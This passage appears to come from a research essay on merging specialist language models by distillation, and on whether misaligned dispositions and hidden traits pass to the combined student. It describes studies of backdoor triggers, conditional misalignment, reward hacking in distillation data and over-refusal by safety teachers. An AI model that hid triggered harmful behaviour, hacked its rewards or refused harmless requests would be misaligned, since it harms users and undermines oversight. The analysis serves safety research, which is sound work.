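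The mathematics result matters for consolidation because a mathematics specialist normally supervises only mathematics. Even when Askin and colleagues had students match a misaligned teacher's probabilities on correct reference solutions, 21.8% of the students' answers were misaligned afterwards. Giving a specialist only prompts from its own domain may therefore reduce the spread of its dispositions, but it doesn't prevent it.

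The teacher affected the students' misalignment more than the model that wrote the training text did. With a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, a teacher misaligned on medical tutoring produced students with a misalignment rate of 52.8% when they trained on its own text, and 51.7% when they trained on text from a model misaligned on sports summaries. When the sports model was the teacher and the medical model wrote the text, the rate was only 12.8%.

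Askin and colleagues also tested the reverse, distilling an aligned teacher into students that had become misaligned through narrow training. All three methods brought misalignment close to the original model's level, whereas misaligned teachers had passed on only part of their misalignment. The researchers suggest that the models' extensive earlier safety training made good behaviour easier to restore than to remove. An aligned teacher might be less effective if the student's misalignment came from longer or broader training.

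These experiments still differ from consolidation in practice. Their teachers were deliberately and severely misaligned, whereas a specialist's unintended changes would usually be smaller. Askin and colleagues and Tang and colleagues both trained their on-policy students with LoRA, while developers of large models often train all the weights. The results of Feng and colleagues, who did not test on-policy distillation, suggest that training all the weights weakens the transfer of hidden traits and that more data strengthens it again.

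### Abilities that a fresh student leaves behind

A model can also have abilities that it doesn't normally show. Developers sometimes try to remove a dangerous ability by "unlearning", which trains the model to stop showing it, but a little further training often brings the ability back. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (Lee, Foote and colleagues, 2025) studied whether distillation passes on such latent abilities.

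The researchers trained one small model on English and Korean and another on English alone, then used the English-only model as the teacher for two students. One student started from the bilingual model's weights and the other from random weights. Both came to match the teacher's outputs very closely. When each student was then trained on Korean, the one that had started from the bilingual model quickly became good at it, while the other learned about as slowly as the English-only teacher did. The results were similar with multiplication and division in place of Korean. Two models can therefore behave almost identically while one still has an ability stored in its weights that the other lacks.

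In practice, developers rarely have a teacher that never learned the unwanted ability. Lee and colleagues therefore suppressed the ability in an existing model and distilled that model into a network with random weights. The new student was much slower to relearn the ability than the suppressed model was. Training from random weights takes a lot of compute, so they also tried a student that was only partly random, with weights

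(1 − α) θ + α β N,

where θ is the suppressed model's weights, N is random noise and β sets the scale of the noise. A higher α makes the ability harder to recover, but the student then needs more distillation to regain its other skills. At its strongest setting, the method made the ability as hard to relearn as if the model had never seen the unwanted data, with 60% to 80% of the compute of retraining from scratch.

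A student that starts from the specialists' shared checkpoint resembles the student that started from the bilingual model, so it probably keeps the checkpoint's latent abilities even if none of its teachers displays them. Starting from random weights would avoid this, but the student would have to relearn everything and would not start close to its teachers, which on-policy distillation seems to require. Random weights would not reliably keep out a teacher's dispositions either, since preferences still passed between models with different initial weights in Tang and colleagues' on-policy experiments.

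## What happens to specialists' differing dispositions in a combined model

Most experiments on trait transfer use one teacher and one student, but a student with several teachers may receive conflicting traits. Suppose a developer trains a medical specialist that becomes cautious and a trading specialist that becomes willing to take large risks, then distils both into one model. The medical specialist's caution could spread to every domain, including trading. It could stay confined to medical questions, while the student still takes risks when it trades. The two traits could average out, making the student moderately careful everywhere. Or both could disappear, leaving the student about as cautious as the checkpoint both specialists were trained from.

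### Telling the outcomes apart

A developer could count how often each model recommends the safer of two options in medicine, in trading and in a domain that neither specialist covers, such as travel. Suppose the checkpoint does so 60% of the time, the medical specialist 90% and the trading specialist 20%, whatever the domain. With these invented rates, the student's results would be:

| Safer option chosen (%) | Medicine | Trading | Travel |
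|---|---|---|---|
| Medical caution spreads | 90 | 90 | 90 |
| Each attitude stays confined | 90 | 20 | 60 |
| The attitudes average out | 55 | 55 | 55 |
| Both disappear | 60 | 60 | 60 |

Averaging and disappearance look almost the same here, because the average of 90% and 20% is 55%, which is close to 60%. Changing the training mixture would distinguish them. If the medical specialist supplied three-quarters of the training, averaging would raise the student's rate to about 72%, but disappearance would leave it at 60%. The developer also has to test both specialists in every domain. If the trading specialist is reckless only about trading, a student with the same pattern may have copied it.

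The formula for Fisher merging suggests how similar training could lead to different outcomes. Suppose one weight controls caution in every domain, and the medical specialist raised it by 1 while the trading specialist lowered it by 1. If the two domains have equal shares of the training and medical answers are nine times as sensitive to this weight as trading answers, the combined change is (9 × 1 + 1 × (−1)) / 10 = +0.8. The student would then be nearly as cautious about trades as the medical specialist. If the answers were equally sensitive, the changes would cancel. But if separate weights control caution in the two domains, the student could keep both dispositions.

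### A hidden channel that weakens with more teachers

Chauhan and Shah (2026), in *Covert Trait Propagation Is Representation Alignment*, found that adding teachers can block the transfer of a hidden trait. They used small networks that recognise handwritten digits. Each teacher has ten outputs for the digits and three extra outputs that its training ignores. The student starts from the same random weights as its teacher, sees only random noise, and learns to match the three extra outputs. Its digit outputs receive no training, but it still recognises 64.3% of real digits, compared with 10% for guessing.

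The researchers then averaged the extra outputs of several teachers that had started from different random weights. The student's accuracy fell to 34.8% with two teachers, 24.3% with three and 19.8% with five. The averaged outputs contained roughly 1.8 bits of information about the digits, about as much as one teacher's, so the student must have become worse at using it. Chauhan and Shah argue that a shared starting point lets the student's internal features line up with the teacher's, whereas unrelated teachers pull those features towards incompatible arrangements.

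They suggest that distilling from several teachers might therefore prevent hidden traits from passing, but they have not tested this in a realistic pipeline. It may not work for specialists from one checkpoint, whose features start out lined up with the student's and with one another's. If teacher k has weight w_k and differs from the checkpoint by Δ_k, the quadratic approximation from the previous section says that one training step towards the teachers' average moves the student by about

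η F Σ_k w_k Δ_k.

When the teachers' outputs are averaged, a change that all the teachers share keeps its full size, and opposite changes cancel. A change that only one of five equally weighted teachers made shrinks to a fifth. This doesn't apply to MOPD with routing, which doesn't average the teachers' outputs. The experiment with digit teachers doesn't show what happens when teachers have opposite traits, because those teachers had all learned the same skill.

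Another of Chauhan and Shah's results may be more relevant to specialists. Training a single teacher with a higher learning rate moved its weights further from the shared start. The teacher still recognised 94.8% of digits, but its student's accuracy dropped to 10.4%, about chance. If language models behave similarly, a specialist that has drifted far from its checkpoint would pass on less through hidden channels. It could still pass on a disposition such as caution openly, by giving cautious words higher probabilities.

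### Opposed traits in one teacher

Conflicting traits do not always average out. Zhao and Zhong prompted a teacher model to have two named favourite colours, then trained a student on number lists the teacher generated. They tested 50 pairs whose colours change the model's activations in similar directions and 50 pairs whose colours change them in opposed directions. The control student was trained the same way, but its teacher's prompt said only that it loved "two colors", without naming them.

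In 58% of the opposed pairs, one colour rose above the control and the other fell below it, compared with 22% of the similar pairs. The average gap between the two colours was also larger for opposed pairs, at 5.38 nats versus 3.05. If opposed preferences cancelled, both colours would end up close to the control. A student might therefore end up clearly cautious or clearly reckless rather than halfway between.

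This is only an analogy, because a favourite colour is much simpler than an attitude to risk and because both preferences came from the same teacher. Any number list could therefore carry traces of both, whereas each specialist supervises different prompts. *Scaling Model-Generated Distillation Data Can Make Latent Teacher Traits More Recoverable* (2026) describes a similar design, in which one teacher has a favourite animal and a favourite plant.

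### The closest test with a misaligned specialist

No one appears to have published an experiment that distils several language-model specialists, including one that flatters users or exploits its reward, into one student and tests whether the student does the same. Researchers could run such a test with a small model by training two specialists with known, opposite dispositions from one checkpoint, combining them by MOPD and measuring the rates in the table above.

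Guo, Ma and colleagues (2026) come closest in *On-Policy Distillation for LLM Safety*, which uses two teachers, one of them misaligned. They fine-tuned a chat model on database queries mixed with 1,500 harmful answers. The resulting specialist wrote good queries but gave harmful answers to about 62% of harmful requests. This specialist then taught the student on database examples, while the original chat model taught it on harmful requests. The student started from the misaligned specialist's weights and, despite the paper's title, trained on fixed examples rather than its own outputs.

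With a Llama model, the student's rate of harmful answers fell from 62.1% to 2.4%, and the student wrote database queries slightly better than before. Guo and colleagues warn that the rate rises to 19.7% when a user replaces the model's usual prompt template (the standard text around each message) with a plainer one, but the original model already gave harmful answers 18.6% of the time with that template. The student was almost as safe as its safety teacher, so the specialist's harmful disposition had nearly disappeared.

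The result was worse when the attack used the usual template and the repair used the plainer one. The student then gave harmful answers 35.6% of the time with the usual template. Training on about four times as many examples lowered this only to 26.0%. Part of the disposition remained in a setting that the safety teacher had not covered.

The misaligned specialist's supervision on database examples did not seem to add any harm. When the researchers replaced it with a clean specialist, one that had never seen the harmful answers, the rate stayed at 2.4% with the usual template and was slightly higher with the plainer template. But database queries leave little room for bad advice, so a misaligned medical specialist would probably pass on more harm.

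### The case that the differences return

Distillation trains the student to match a specialist's manner as well as its skill. For example, the student is trained to reproduce a medical specialist's warnings to see a doctor along with its correct diagnoses. If each prompt is routed to the specialist for its domain, a perfect student would be as cautious about medicine as the medical specialist and as reckless about trading as the trading specialist, so one model would contain the differences that developed while the copies trained separately.

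Students pick up their teachers' dispositions while learning ordinary tasks. *Imprinting* (2026) compares teachers that were more averse to harm, or more accepting of it, with an unmodified teacher. With Qwen3 teachers, all three students shifted in their teacher's direction on a measure of harm avoidance. The effect was weaker and less consistent with Mistral teachers. It also occurred with on-policy distillation. Each student had only one teacher, so there was no other specialist whose disposition could counteract the shift.

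One model can also have different dispositions for different prompts. Song and Zheng describe ORBIT, which combines specialists that learned to reason at different lengths into a student with a separate mode for each length. They also describe an attack in which a teacher behaves harmfully only when a trigger appears in the prompt. The student learned the harmful response to the trigger, but became better at refusing harmful requests that didn't contain it. The attack required prompts containing the trigger during distillation.

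Ordinary training data can create such a split without a deliberate trigger. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on a mixture of 20% insecure code and 80% helpful conversation. The model gave misaligned answers to standard questions less than 0.4% of the time, but 22.3% of the time when the prompt asked for the answer as a Python string. It was fine-tuned on examples rather than distilled from several teachers, but MOPD with routing has a similar structure, because each specialist's disposition is associated with a recognisable kind of prompt.

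The boundary may not follow the developer's domains, though. Askin and colleagues trained a teacher to give bad answers in medical tutoring and distilled it on harmless prompts from many subjects. The student gave misaligned answers to 45.2% of financial tutoring questions, but only 25.8% of requests to summarise sports material. Across their experiments, misalignment spread more easily to a new subject than to a new type of task. Distilling a cautious medical adviser might therefore make the student more cautious when giving financial advice before it changes how the student summarises medical papers.

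In that experiment, the medical teacher supervised the other subjects directly, which routing would prevent. However, routing does not fully stop one teacher's disposition from affecting prompts assigned to another. In the experiment on tool calls, the student became more likely to call a tool even on prompts that the other teacher supervised.

### The case that the differences fade

The opposite argument is that the student has only one set of weights, so it can't easily hold every specialist's disposition at once. Competing signals would weaken the most extreme dispositions, and a teacher trained for alignment could correct any that remained.

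The *Beam Model Technical Report* gives some evidence that a specialist's dispositions weakened in a released model. Beam's developers sent all safety prompts to the alignment expert. Reinforcement learning had raised that expert's refusals of harmful requests by 8.3% and lowered its compliance with harmless ones by 10.5%, in relative terms. During distillation, the student lost some useful caution and some excessive caution, as refusals fell by 4.4% and compliance rose by 9.9%. If these changes led to Beam's published rates of 88.9% and 81.5%, the alignment expert refused about 93% of harmful requests and complied with about 74% of harmless ones.

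This could be the result of averaging with the agentic expert, or of the student learning only partly from the alignment expert. But the student kept all of the alignment expert's gains on another of Beam's tests, an index of factual knowledge that penalises wrong answers. The agentic expert scored 0.2, the alignment expert 10.7 and the student 11.3. The alignment expert had supervised all the prompts about knowing when to answer.

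Averaging can also lose the strengths of both teachers. *Constitutional On-Policy Safe Distillation* (2026) reports a test with a teacher that mixed a safety-trained model with the original model. The student did not fully inherit either the safety-trained model's ability to tell which requests to refuse or the original's expressiveness.

Sometimes an unwanted disposition disappears. The safety teacher in *SafeSteer* (2026) refused nearly all of 805 harmless instructions, but its student became safer without refusing harmless requests. According to Song and Zheng, this method applies the loss to only some tokens. Ordinary MOPD has no comparable filter to separate a teacher's useful caution from its excessive caution.

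An alignment teacher may work best when distillation is on-policy. In *Can Native Safety Travel?* (2026), a 1.7-billion-parameter student learned from a teacher of the same size that had received safety training from the start. On-policy distillation brought the student closest to the teacher's resistance to attacks, while off-policy distillation could leave it less resistant than ordinary safety training would. In on-policy distillation, the teacher can correct the student's own first steps towards a harmful answer.

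Alignment teachers can therefore pass on caution, but the results of Guo and colleagues suggest that this depends on which prompts they supervise. An alignment teacher that supervises no trading questions may do little to reduce a specialist's recklessness on them. On present evidence, the combined model seems more likely to inherit a weakened form of a specialist's disposition, mainly on prompts like that specialist's own, than to inherit all of it or none of it.

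### Auditing the specialists first

A disposition is easier to correct in one specialist than to trace in a combined model. Beam's developers trained the alignment expert on tool-use tasks in which users sometimes left out information, so it had to ask follow-up questions. It then began asking unnecessary questions in ordinary conversations. The developers reduced the problem before combining the experts by adding two graders that penalised this and similar habits.

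Even a rare habit in the distillation data is worth finding, because it can affect later training. *Countdown-Code* (2026) trained models on about 15,600 distillation examples, of which roughly 190 (1.2%) showed reward hacking, meaning that they earned the reward without properly solving the task. Those examples greatly affected how much the models hacked in later reinforcement learning. This matters especially if the combined model becomes the checkpoint for another round of specialists.

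An audit can still miss a disposition that appears only in unusual contexts. There also seems to be no study of how well audits of the specialists predict the behaviour of the combined model.

### Testing the student outside each domain

A student can pass a standard safety test even if it has kept a harmful disposition. In another experiment from *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were for poisonous fish dishes. The model gave no misaligned answers to ordinary questions. But when the user mentioned being bored on a fishing trip, 8.7% of its answers were misaligned, compared with none when the user mentioned being bored on a road trip.

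Tests of a combined model should therefore mix cues from different specialists' domains. For the medical and trading specialists, a tester could ask for investment advice in a conversation about an illness, or for medical advice in the format of a trading report. The tester could then see whether the combined model's attitude to risk depends on the kind of decision being made or on the surrounding words.

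Beam's developers ran a test of this kind to look for "split-braining", in which a student switches between its teachers' behaviours according to superficial cues. They put difficult reasoning problems inside conversational prompts and found no significant loss of reasoning ability. However, models sometimes did not respond to small prompt changes, such as a different output format, and needed stronger cues to show the alignment expert's behaviour. This suggests that some behaviour stayed tied to the kind of prompt associated with one expert. The test provides more evidence about reasoning than about caution or honesty.

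### Comparing the student with the original checkpoint

Comparing the student with the original checkpoint shows which dispositions are new. In the database experiment, the student's 19.7% rate of harmful answers would look like misalignment returning if the original's rate, 18.6%, were not known. The comparison takes little work because the developer already has the checkpoint and can run the same tests on it. However, the comparison can't show whether the original checkpoint was safe.

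A developer could also look for a hidden trait in the weights. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) proposes training on several datasets and averaging the resulting weight changes. The method assumes that the trait pushes the weights in the same direction every time, while the effects of particular skills vary, so the average mostly shows the trait.

Applied to specialists, this method might reveal a disposition they all share, for example because the same flawed grader scored their answers. It would be less useful for finding one specialist's recklessness, which would shrink in the average. The method also assumes that the trait isn't needed for the tasks, but good medical advice requires some caution.
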